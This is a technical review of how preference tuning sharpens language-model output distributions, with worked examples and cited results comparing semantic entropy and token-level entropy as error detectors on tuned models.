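Under this objective, the reward model scores each answer on its own, without comparing it with other samples. Samples repeat because a few answers end up with nearly all the probability. This differs from Liu's suggestion that preference tuning reduces the differences between samples by rewarding consistent outputs.

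### Sharpening by a power

The optimum sharpens the reference distribution in a particularly simple way if the reward itself rises with the reference probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it does, because people who rate answers favour typical text. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

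where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias towards typical text. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Equally useful answers have the same exponential factor, so tuning just raises their reference probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescales them. This is like sampling from the reference model at temperature $1/\gamma$, except that the temperature applies to whole answers, not to individual tokens.

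The idea has some support from psychology experiments, which have found that people like familiar text and find easily read text more believable. *Verbalized Sampling* also tests it on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

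The $\alpha$ estimate of 0.57 comes from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of $n$ tokens, the power would therefore be $1 + \alpha/(\beta n)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is only 1.06 for 100 tokens, compared with 6.7 if the estimate is put into the formula unadjusted. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or completeness, so raters may have had good reasons for preferring the more probable ones. The HelpSteer result is therefore better evidence that the bias exists than that it is large.

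If the bias is real, even a perfectly estimated reward would reproduce it, and collecting more preferences of the same kind wouldn't help (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026).

Suppose the power is 4 and two questions each have two possible answers, with one wording per answer. The model is less certain about question A than question B.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
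|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | 0.70 | 0.967 | 0.90 | 0.9998 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.611 | 0.144 | 0.325 | 0.0015 |
| Chance that ten samples agree | 3% | 72% | 35% | 99.8% |

For question A, 0.70 to the fourth power is 0.2401 and 0.30 to the fourth power is 0.0081, so the top answer's new probability is 0.2401/(0.2401 + 0.0081), or 0.967. A's entropy falls by 76% and B's by more than 99%, but A's is still higher.

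Ten samples usually can't detect this difference after tuning, because there is a 72% chance that both questions get a semantic entropy of zero. Suppose all the wrong answers in a test set come from questions like A and all the right ones from questions like B. Exact probabilities would give an AUROC of 1 before and after tuning, while semantic entropy from ten samples would fall from 0.87 to 0.64. More samples would help with question A, where about 21 give an even chance of seeing the second answer, but question B would need about 4,500.

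If the answers are single tokens, the entropies in the table are also token-level entropies. AUROC depends only on how entropy ranks the answers, so the measure can stay useful even when tuning removes most of the entropy. The share of token-level entropy that a tuned model retains is therefore a poor guide to whether the measure still detects errors.

### When the ranking changes

Raising every question's answer probabilities to the same power and renormalizing is guaranteed to preserve the order of the questions' entropies only if each question has two possible answers. Suppose one question has answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, while another has one answer at 0.7 and ten at 0.03 each. Before tuning, their entropies are 0.67 and 1.30 nats. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power reverses the order, leaving the first question with 0.45 nats and the second with less than 0.001,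 because it nearly eliminates the second question's ten small alternatives.

Sharpening also penalises meanings that can be expressed in many ways. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6, split equally between six wordings, and a wrong answer has a single wording with a probability of 0.4. Each right wording then has a probability of 0.1. If sharpening raises each wording's probability to the fourth power, the wrong answer ends up with 98% of the total. The tuned model is then confidently wrong on a question that the reference model would usually get right, even though the reward didn't favour the wrong answer for being wrong.

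The damage is more direct when raters do favour a particular wrong answer, such as a common misconception. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the misconception 0.4, and the reward model scores the misconception one point higher. With $\beta = 0.2$, tuning multiplies the odds of the misconception by $e^5$, or 148, so its probability rises to 0.99 and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.06 nats.

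On another question, the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the reward is neutral, so tuning leaves the entropy at 0.33. The question the model was more likely to get wrong had the higher entropy before tuning, but has the lower entropy afterwards. Taking more samples or computing exact probabilities can't correct this, because the error is now in the model's distribution.

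Errors of this kind might explain why wrong answers had lower token-level entropy than right ones in half of Liu's TruthfulQA categories. But Liu didn't make this comparison for the base model, which may have been just as confident in the same misconceptions.

### Less variation in wording

Tuning could even make token-level entropy a better error detector by removing differences in wording. Suppose a base model always gives the correct answer to one question but phrases it in eight equally likely ways, for a sequence entropy of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. On another question, it splits evenly between two answers, each with two equally likely wordings, for a sequence entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The first question has the higher sequence entropy, even though the model's answer varies only on the second. If tuning leaves one wording per answer, the entropies become 0 and 0.69 nats, which puts the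 questions in the correct order.

Cheng and colleagues' regression is consistent with this, since a given difference in entropy per token went with a larger difference in semantic diversity in tuned models. But tuning doesn't always reduce variation in wording. In OLMo 3, answers became more alike in meaning while their vocabulary stayed as varied or became more varied. This explanation is therefore more plausible for short factual answers, where a tuned model may settle on one standard phrasing, than for explanations and stories. Researchers could test it by measuring the entropy of wording within each semantic cluster at successive checkpoints.

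### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for cases in which a tuned model gives almost no weight to what some raters prefer. At $\beta = 1$, the tuned model's odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer $a$, but the reference model gives it only 1% of the two answers' combined probability. The tuned model then gives $a$ just 2.3%, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the tuned model does too, whatever the reward.

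Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided starting points are common. For random pairs of answers to the same prompt, Llama-2-7B usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect differences in length are responsible, since every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same general family doesn't remove the problem, because the reference model still sets the starting odds.

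Liu cites preference collapse to explain why tuned models repeat themselves, but the term describes a mismatch between the model's preferences and the raters', not a loss of variety relative to the base model. In the example above, tuning raised the rarer answer's share from 1% to 2.3%. The two answers in a pair may also mean the same thing, and then a lopsided split between them doesn't affect semantic entropy.

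### The squeezing effect and reinforcement learning

Training moves toward the optimum in steps, and individual steps can narrow a model in ways the formula doesn't predict. One example is the "squeezing effect" in DPO, which Tomihari credits to Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). It occurs when DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer and most of the lost probability, along with some from other answers, goes to the answer that was already most likely.

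The cause is the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores for the tokens (logits) into probabilities. To lower the log-probability of a rejected token $l$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logits $z$ as follows:

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1-p_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i \quad (i\neq l)$$

When training pushes down one token, every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable token's logit rises the most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and training pushes down the last. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.82, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01. The top token gains twelve percentage points. Only four of these come from the rejected token, and the rest come from the two middle tokens, which no rater had rejected. Entropy falls from 0.91 to 0.62 nats.

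DPO also raises the probability of the preferred answer. While the two answers share the same preceding text, that update cancels the increases for the other tokens. Once the answers diverge, the rejected answer's later tokens have no counterpart in the same context. The squeezing can then spread to other contexts because the model uses the same weights in all of them.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, finds that the effect occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", an answer the model already gives low probability. By the formula, when $p_l$ is close to zero, an update can remove almost no probability from the rejected answer, but it still raises the other logits by $\eta p_i$. DPO shrinks its updates once the preferred answer is well ahead, but often not by enough. The paper therefore attributes the effect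 to poorly controlled updates on rejected answers, not to preference tuning as such.

Squeezing acts directly on token probabilities, so it can't explain why DPO would not reduce token-level entropy. It fits better with the 26% fall in Zephyr's token-level entropy during DPO.

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output distribution through positive rewards too. Tomihari found that feature vectors, the internal representations from which the final layer calculates the logits, pointed in similar directions across different contexts. Their average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction. Tomihari proves that if the vectors never point in opposing directions, one component of each update raises a rewarded token's logit more than any other token's, whatever the context. Because the model samples its own training answers, tokens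 that are already likely receive these boosts most often.

Tomihari also split the training data into high-reward and low-reward halves. After one pass through the data, the entropy of the first token averaged 1.52 nats with training on the high-reward half and 2.44 nats with training on the low-reward half. This fits the explanation, but the other component of the updates can work differently, and Tomihari argues that effective learning depends on it.

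### Entropy neurons

If tuning acted like a lower temperature, it might work through "entropy neurons", which can change a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. These neurons have large weights but little direct effect on the differences between logits. They act through layer normalisation, which rescales the model's internal values, and so make all the logits larger or smaller together.

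Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for entropy neurons in base and tuned Llama and Mistral models. In the last layer containing them, they took the quarter with the largest weights, then picked the ten whose effect was most even across the vocabulary. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weight statistics. Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between the models.

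The comparison makes it unlikely that tuning builds a new set of entropy neurons, but it covers only the neurons' weights, not how strongly they activate. The same ten neurons could respond more strongly after tuning because earlier layers have changed. Researchers could test this by copying these neurons' activations from the base model into the tuned one and checking whether its entropy rises.

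### Does good text need token-level entropy?

A softmax with finite logits gives every token a nonzero probability, so tuning can't reduce token-level entropy to exactly zero. This makes Liu's claim trivially true in one sense, regardless of the quality of the text. The claim is interesting only if answers get worse as entropy approaches zero.

Removing entropy need not lower the quality of a single answer. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their quality scores are 8, 7 and 5. Its average score is 7.1. A model that always gave the first answer would score 8 and have no entropy. An average can never exceed the best score that goes into it, so some zero-entropy model is always at least as good. Similarly, greedy decoding produces one fixed text however much entropy the underlying distributions have. If tuning removed that entropy without changing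 the top token at any step, the greedy text would be identical.

This argument shows only that a good low-entropy model exists, not that training will produce one. A model that over-optimises a flawed reward may become repetitive and lose entropy at the same time. In that case the flawed reward causes the bad text, and adding entropy back wouldn't fix the text.

The available measurements also show large drops in entropy without a loss of quality. On MMLU, tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B's choice entropy by 70% and left its accuracy almost unchanged. In Tomihari's experiment, rewards rose while the entropy of the first token fell. Neither result shows whether lower entropy makes long texts worse, because MMLU tests only multiple-choice answers and Tomihari's rewards came from the reward model that training had optimised for.

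Liu's own results fit poorly with the claim. Token-level entropy had an AUROC of 0.622 on TruthfulQA for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.537 for Qwen3-4B and 0.490 for Qwen3-14B. Liu suggests that the larger models do worse because tuning makes all their answers equally fluent. If that is right, tuning can remove the link between entropy and errors while the text remains good.

There is clearer evidence that too much entropy harms text. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which changes the optimum to

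$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}$$

In theory, this makes the model's choices match the raters' preferences exactly, but the small model OPT-1.3B no longer wrote readable text. Its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48.

The optimum fails because it no longer includes the reference model, which had kept nonsense improbable. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. One sensible answer would need a reward about 216 points higher than theirs to be as probable as all of those strings combined. No reward model trained on human comparisons gives scores that far apart.

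Xiao and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign of good text, but they calculate it on the model's own answers, so it is close to the branching factor. A perplexity of 2,344 therefore mainly shows that the model had become nearly random. The unreadable examples they print are better evidence that the text was poor.

The remedy gives the entropy bonus only to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. The resulting text reads naturally. On Llama-2-7B at $\beta = 1$, the best version also matched the reward model's preferences more closely than standard RLHF, with a divergence of 1.57 compared with 2.23. So entropy is harmless, and even useful, when spread over sensible answers.

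Researchers could test Liu's claim directly by training several versions of one SFT model with increasingly strong penalties on token-level entropy. Raters would then judge single answers from each version without knowing which version produced them. The claim would be weakened if the ratings held steady while entropy fell towards zero.

### The cost of low variety

Variety across answers can be useful even when it doesn't raise single-answer accuracy. Suppose one model has a 40% chance of solving each of 100 problems on every attempt, and another always gives the same solution to each problem and solves 40 of them. Both have a single-answer accuracy of 40%. With ten independent attempts per problem, the first model would solve about 99 at least once, while the second would still solve 40. The first model is therefore more useful to anyone who can check the solutions. Variety across answers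 also helps someone who wants several different stories.

Reinforcement learning depends on this variety. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. In entropy collapse, a model becomes so certain during training that it no longer tries alternatives.

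Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied where entropy matters during this training in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*. High-entropy tokens were rare but often marked decisions in the reasoning. Raising the sampling temperature made these tokens more frequent, up to a point, but lowered accuracy. The best temperature for producing a single accurate answer is therefore not the best one for learning.

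GRPO's limit on update size can also hold back rare tokens. GRPO normally stops raising a token's probability once that probability is 20% above its previous value, so a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012 before the limit applies, while one at 0.8 can reach 0.96. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises this limit to 28%, but high-entropy tokens still often reach it.

Loosening the lower limit can backfire. Wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones, so they contribute more tokens to the updates. If the algorithm also lets the probabilities of high-entropy tokens fall quickly, those probabilities collapse and the model's answers become shorter. The paper's method, HAPO, adjusts the temperature, advantages and limits according to each token's entropy. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

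| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.26 |
| Archer (looser limits for high-entropy tokens) | 45.63 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 46.15 |
| DAPO | 46.97 |
| HAPO | 50.04 |

Managing entropy during training therefore seems to improve the final model. But HAPO changes four things at once, so its three-point gain over DAPO can't be credited to entropy alone, and adding a plain entropy bonus to GRPO gained less than one point. These results also concern what a model can learn, not whether a finished model needs entropy to write well.

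### Tuning methods that preserve variety

Several methods try to keep more variety during preference tuning. Liu describes H-DPO as adding an entropy bonus to DPO, and Soft Preference Learning as splitting the KL penalty into parts that can have different weights. DivPO changes the training data instead. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as filtering candidate answers to keep those that are good but rare. The survey also lists CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

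The effect of an entropy bonus follows from the KL penalty, which is made up of two terms:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \beta\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

The first rewards entropy and the second rewards staying with answers that the reference model considers probable. If the entropy term gets its own weight $\eta$ while the other keeps $\beta$, the new optimum is

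$$\pi_{\eta}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\eta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\eta}\right) \propto \pi^*(y\mid x)^{\beta/\eta}$$

This is the ordinary optimum raised to the power $\beta/\eta$. Increasing the entropy weight is therefore equivalent to sampling whole answers from the ordinary tuned model at a higher temperature. Setting $\eta = 4\beta$ would exactly undo the sharpening in the earlier example. The top answers would return to 0.70 and 0.90, and the AUROC of semantic entropy to 0.87.

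Flattening the distribution wouldn't correct a ranking that the reward had reversed. The probability of the misconception, which tuning had raised to 0.99, would fall to 0.76, but the probability of the right answer on the neutral question would also fall, from 0.90 to 0.63, so the wrong answer would still look more certain. Flattening also makes nonsense more likely. An answer that was $10^{12}$ times less probable than a good one would be only 1,000 times less probable, and there are far more than 1,000 such answers, so together they would be more probable than the good one. This may limit how large the entropy weight can be before the text gets worse.

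Recovering variety may not require retraining, since *Verbalized Sampling* gets more varied answers from tuned models by changing only the prompt. Liu proposes measuring the single-cluster rates of models trained with H-DPO, Soft Preference Learning and DivPO. A lower rate alone wouldn't show that semantic entropy detects errors better. The test should therefore also report the AUROC of both entropy measures and the quality of single answers, for each method and for standard DPO from the same SFT checkpoint.

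## Which measure detects errors better on tuned models?

In most published comparisons on tuned models, semantic entropy detects errors better than scores based on token probabilities. Its lead is large for sentence-length answers and usually small for answers of a few words. In Liu's TruthfulQA test, token-level entropy did better. But few of these comparisons include token-level entropy itself. Most compare semantic entropy with the entropy of whole sampled answers or the log-probability of the chosen tokens.

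### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six tuned models: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama 2 Chat had gone through SFT and RLHF, the others only through SFT. The researchers took 400 test questions each from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). The models gave one-sentence answers averaging 96 characters. The researchers compared each answer with the reference answers using an automatic procedure that they had checked against human judgements.

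Semantic entropy from ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 pairings of model and dataset. Naive entropy, which treats every distinct wording as a different answer, averaged 0.691. P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is right, averaged 0.698.

The gap comes from differences in wording, as one of their examples shows. When asked which construction sector refineries and mills belong to, Llama 2 Chat answered the industrial sector every time but varied the phrasing. Naive entropy flagged the answer as a likely error, and semantic entropy did not.

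Semantic entropy's average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the three model families. If RLHF had badly damaged the measure, its AUROC should have been clearly lower on Llama 2 Chat than on the two families without RLHF. The families differ in many other ways, though, so the similar scores are only weak evidence about the effect of preference tuning.

These results are compatible with Liu's AUROC of 0.548 on TruthfulQA. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that normally accompany some of their questions because the models were otherwise right too often. A model that lacks a fact tends to guess differently each time, whereas a model may consistently repeat the misconceptions that TruthfulQA's questions invite.

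The overall AUROC of semantic entropy can depend heavily on the mix of errors. Suppose semantic entropy separates varying errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.85, but separates consistent errors from right answers no better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. If 17% of errors are consistent, the overall AUROC is 0.17 × 0.5 + 0.83 × 0.85, or 0.79. If 86% are consistent, it is 0.55. The same measure on the same model could therefore produce either result, depending on the questions.

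### Short factual answers

Semantic entropy has less of an advantage when answers are only a few words long. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) used the same five datasets but told the models to answer as briefly as possible. They drew ten samples at temperature 1, with a limit of 50 tokens, and graded a separate low-temperature answer against the reference answer. Their predictive entropy, like naive entropy, is calculated over whole answers without grouping them by meaning. The table gives AUROCs for one tuned model and one base model.

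| Dataset | Falcon-7B-Instruct, semantic | Falcon-7B-Instruct, predictive | Llama-2-7B base, semantic | Llama-2-7B base, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.750 | 0.784 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.785 | 0.757 |
| NQ-Open | 0.716 | 0.671 | 0.775 | 0.750 |
| SVAMP | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.878 | 0.841 |
| BioASQ | 0.831 | 0.655 | 0.852 | 0.819 |

Semantic entropy leads by an average of 0.046 on Falcon and 0.031 on Llama, compared with 0.099 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Without the BioASQ dataset, its average lead on Falcon falls to 0.013. The standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.04, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

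Answer length probably explains part of the contrast with the 2024 results. A sentence can be worded in more ways than a phrase, so predictive entropy includes more variation unrelated to the answer. The two studies also used different models and entailment classifiers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length.

The gain for selective prediction is smaller still. Raveendran and colleagues also averaged the accuracy of the accepted answers over every possible cut-off. On Falcon, the mean over the five datasets was 0.389 with semantic entropy and 0.365 with predictive entropy, a difference of about 2.4 correct answers per hundred accepted.

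*The Origins of Stochasticity* reports an AUROC of 67.2 for mean token-level entropy and 80.6 for semantic entropy, apparently on the same questions. That 13-point lead is larger than any in the table except Falcon's on BioASQ. It contradicts Liu's result, so token-level entropy isn't consistently stronger even when researchers test it directly.

### Mathematics

A mathematical solution can contain hundreds of tokens but end in a single number, so its meaning is easy to compare. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested whether a small model's uncertainty can show when to pass a question to a larger one. The small model in their main test was Gemma-3 1B, but they don't say whether they used the base or the tuned version, so the result is limited evidence about tuning.

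For each of 250 GSM8K problems, they sampled ten solutions of up to 256 tokens at temperature 0.7. A program extracted the final answers and clustered them. The most common answer counted as the model's answer and was marked right if it matched the reference. Their token score was the average negative log-probability of the tokens in one solution from the largest cluster. This score is related to token-level entropy, but the two can rank answers differently.

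They also ran the test twice on 96 synthetic arithmetic problems, with new samples each time. The table shows each score's AUROC for predicting the small model's errors.

| Score | GSM8K | Synthetic, first run | Synthetic, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Token negative log-probability | 0.647 | 0.431 | 0.433 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.649 | 0.839 | 0.830 |

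The last row is a control that does not use the model's answers. For the synthetic problems, it measures difficulty as the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which a simple program can compute from the question. This predicted errors as well as semantic entropy did, so sampling ten answers per question gave no advantage over it. Before adding this control, the researchers had accepted the synthetic result as a success for semantic entropy.

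On GSM8K, semantic entropy detected errors far better than problem difficulty did, with difficulty measured by the number of calculation lines in the reference solution. Its AUROC was nearly the same, 0.863, on a second sample of 150 problems. The token score did no better than the calculation-line count.

Semantic entropy's better error detection makes sense if a solution's outcome depends on a few early decisions, such as how the model interprets the problem. A misinterpretation in half the samples raises semantic entropy by splitting them between two answers, but it hardly affects token entropy averaged over 200 tokens.

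This advantage requires enough samples. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.791 with three solutions per problem, 0.865 with five, and 0.862 with ten. If an answer from the small model costs one unit and an answer from the large model costs 12, sending every question straight to the large model costs 12 units per question. Drawing ten samples from the small model and sending 56% of the questions to the large one costs 16.7 units per question. A similar policy with five samples cost 11.6 units and was more accurate than the large model alone.

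In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) took more samples only when the estimate of semantic entropy was still uncertain. They matched the usual method's AUROC with 59% of the samples.

Pishehvar and colleagues also warn against changing the outcome a score is meant to predict. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for predicting whether the small model was wrong, but 0.734 for predicting whether the large model would correct it. The small model's samples may disagree just as much on questions both models get wrong as on questions the large model can correct. Comparing AUROCs across the two outcomes would make a score look better or worse only because the outcome changed.

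A router can also improve accuracy very little on some benchmarks. On the synthetic problems, even a router that always made the right decision would have been only 2.1 percentage points more accurate than using the large model every time. The researchers also tried a method that needed less compute, which looked up how the large model had done on similar questions. Its AUROC for predicting the large model's success was 0.908 on the synthetic problems and 0.518 on GSM8K. Similar-looking questions in the synthetic set were equally difficult, so the method was only looking up difficulty there.

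### Long answers and questions with several right answers

There is no comparable head-to-head result for long-form text. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and labelled 150 factual claims by hand. Count-based semantic entropy detected the false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. They couldn't calculate naive or token-level entropy because they didn't have GPT-4's output probabilities.

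Longer answers can also raise semantic entropy by adding details that differ between samples with the same main answer. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra and then added invented details about its region or history. These details put the samples in separate clusters, and semantic entropy nearly reached its maximum. Extracting the short answer before clustering solved the problem. That works for a question with one short answer, but a biography has to be divided into claims first.

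Papers also differ in how they present answers to the entailment classifier. Kuhn and colleagues put the question before each answer so that short answers would make sense. Pishehvar and colleagues found that their template for doing this lowered the entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers, so they removed it. Two papers with similar classifiers can therefore group the same answers differently.

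Both measures work poorly on questions with several right answers. A model that knows fifty European rivers could give ten different right answers when asked ten times to name one. Semantic entropy would then be at its maximum of 2.30 nats, and token-level entropy would be high at the start of each river's name. Neither score can be used to distinguish this model from one that is guessing.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five instruction-tuned models on questions that can have many right answers. BioASQ questions have up to 15 reference answers, and one question in POTATO, a new set of 131 questions, has 722 acceptable answers. They took the value from 100 samples as the true semantic entropy. With ten samples, the usual count-based estimate was too low on average, because many meanings hadn't appeared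 yet. Its mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04 on BioASQ, depending on the model, and between 0.09 and 0.68 on HotpotQA, where each question has one right answer.

The correction is adapted from a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If four of ten samples have meanings that occur only once, the estimated coverage is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. If the samples contain six meanings, the estimated total is then about 6/0.6 = 10. A version of this correction reduced the error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83. The correction makes the estimate of semantic entropy more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the extra meanings are right answers or errors.

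Semantic entropy can still detect errors well when questions have several acceptable answers. It had its highest AUROC on BioASQ with Falcon, and its second-highest there with the Llama base model. This may be because many of the reference answers are different names for the same thing, or because the models usually settle on one of the right answers when they know it. Researchers could test this by reporting AUROC separately for questions with one acceptable meaning and questions with many.

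### How evaluation choices change the result

Every AUROC depends on how the answers were graded. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested semantic entropy on four instruction-tuned models and counted a short answer as right if it contained the reference answer. For the reference "Italian", this rule accepts "Italian is the official language", but it would also accept "It isn't Italian". If the reference for Kenya's official language is "English", the rule rejects "Swahili", which is also right. When the researchers checked by hand, the rule was right in over 95% of cases in English and over 88% in other languages.

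Random marking errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. If half of all answers are wrong and the judge mislabels a share $e$ of right and wrong answers alike, the measured AUROC is

$$0.5 + (1-2e)(A-0.5)$$

where $A$ is the AUROC with perfect labels. A true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.77 if 5% of the labels are wrong and 0.66 if 23% are, which is how often Liu's judge disagreed with the reference answers. Random errors shrink the gap between two scores but don't usually reverse their order.

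Systematic errors in judging correctness can reverse which measure scores better. Suppose a judge measures word overlap with the reference answer "Paris". The answer "The capital city of France is Paris" shares one of its seven words with the reference. Its F1 score is therefore 0.25, and a cut-off of 0.3 marks it as wrong. If a model is always right but answers half the questions with one word and half with a sentence like this, any uncertainty score that rises with length gets an AUROC of 1, even though there are no errors to detect.

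*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) finds that length biases existing benchmarks in this way, through judges based on word overlap or embeddings. It recommends using a language model as the judge, which costs more. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) gives examples of language models giving different verdicts on the same answer, and considers the cost of using several judges.

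Even a good judge can mislabel answers if it receives the wrong text. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, Pishehvar and colleagues first passed only the last sentence of each answer to their judge. One answer correctly called George Rankin a politician, then added a sentence about his years in parliament, so the word "politician" never reached the judge. Passing on the whole answer raised the measured accuracy of their larger model from 12% to 28%, so any AUROC computed from the earlier labels would have been nearly meaningless.

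The choice of which answer to grade can also distort a comparison. Suppose a model gives the right date with probability 0.4 and six wrong dates with probability 0.1 each. Its semantic entropy is high, at 1.75 nats. The greedy answer is right, so if researchers grade it, the high entropy counts as a false alarm. If they instead grade a random sample at temperature 1, the answer is wrong 60% of the time, so the same entropy usually counts as a success.

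Farquhar and colleagues grade a low-temperature answer, which usually matches the greedy one. Ciosek and colleagues wanted to include the probability of the greedy answer as a comparison score but had to use the probability of the low-temperature answer instead. Pishehvar and colleagues grade the most common answer among the samples, so taking more samples changed the answers being graded as well as the uncertainty score. Accuracy rose from 31.2% with three samples to 39.2% with ten.

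A related problem occurs when the two scores come from different sampling settings. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a Qwen model with half a billion parameters chose D on a multiple-choice question, and its token entropy was 0.000 bits. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The paper's explanation for such cases is that small models are certain of each token but not of the answer.

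In the paper's example, each token has a probability above 0.999, yet three of five samples differ from the greedy answer. Answers are often two to five tokens long, so if both scores describe the same distribution, a sample should match the greedy answer at least 99.5% of the time. The chance that three of five differ would then be about one in 800,000. The samples must have come from a flatter distribution or a different prompt, so the example doesn't show which measure detects errors better.

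Averaging token entropy over filler tokens can also make a hard problem score as less uncertain than an easy one. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 40 tokens, four with an entropy of 1 nat and the rest with 0.05, for a mean of 0.145 nats. A hard problem takes 200 tokens, ten with 1 nat and the rest with 0.05, for a mean of 0.098. The hard problem has the lower mean despite having more high-entropy tokens, because predictable connecting text makes up a larger share of its solution.

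Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that this is why their token score fell below chance on synthetic arithmetic, but they haven't tested that explanation. In Liu's experiment, wrong GSM8K solutions had higher mean entropy than right ones, so the pattern isn't general. Summing the entropies instead of averaging them would rank the two problems correctly, at 5.8 and 19.5 nats, but the sum mostly reflects length, which predicted errors on GSM8K better than entropy did.

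Pooling several datasets can make an uncertainty score seem to fail even when it works. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested semantic entropy and five other methods, none of them based on token probabilities, on four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of TruthfulQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Across all the pooled results, semantic entropy from five samples tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Cherif concludes that small models repeat misconceptions when they are wrong and vary their wording when they are right, and reverses the scores.

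But after that reversal, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.307 on TruthfulQA and 0.385 on Natural Questions. The original AUROCs were therefore 0.693 and 0.615, which means wrong answers tended to have higher semantic entropy on both datasets. The opposite pattern in the pooled results may come from differences between the datasets. The models were wrong on 93% of TruthfulQA questions and on very few of the ARC questions. If ARC answers varied more, right answers would have higher entropy overall, even if wrong answers had higher entropy within each dataset.

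The 0.693 isn't strong evidence either, because with an error rate of 93%, the four models together gave only about 14 right answers on TruthfulQA, or three or four each. Pishehvar and colleagues' token score had an AUROC of 0.857 on 15 synthetic problems but 0.43 on 96, which shows how misleading small samples can be. Even on a fixed set of 96 problems, sampling new responses changed semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.037.

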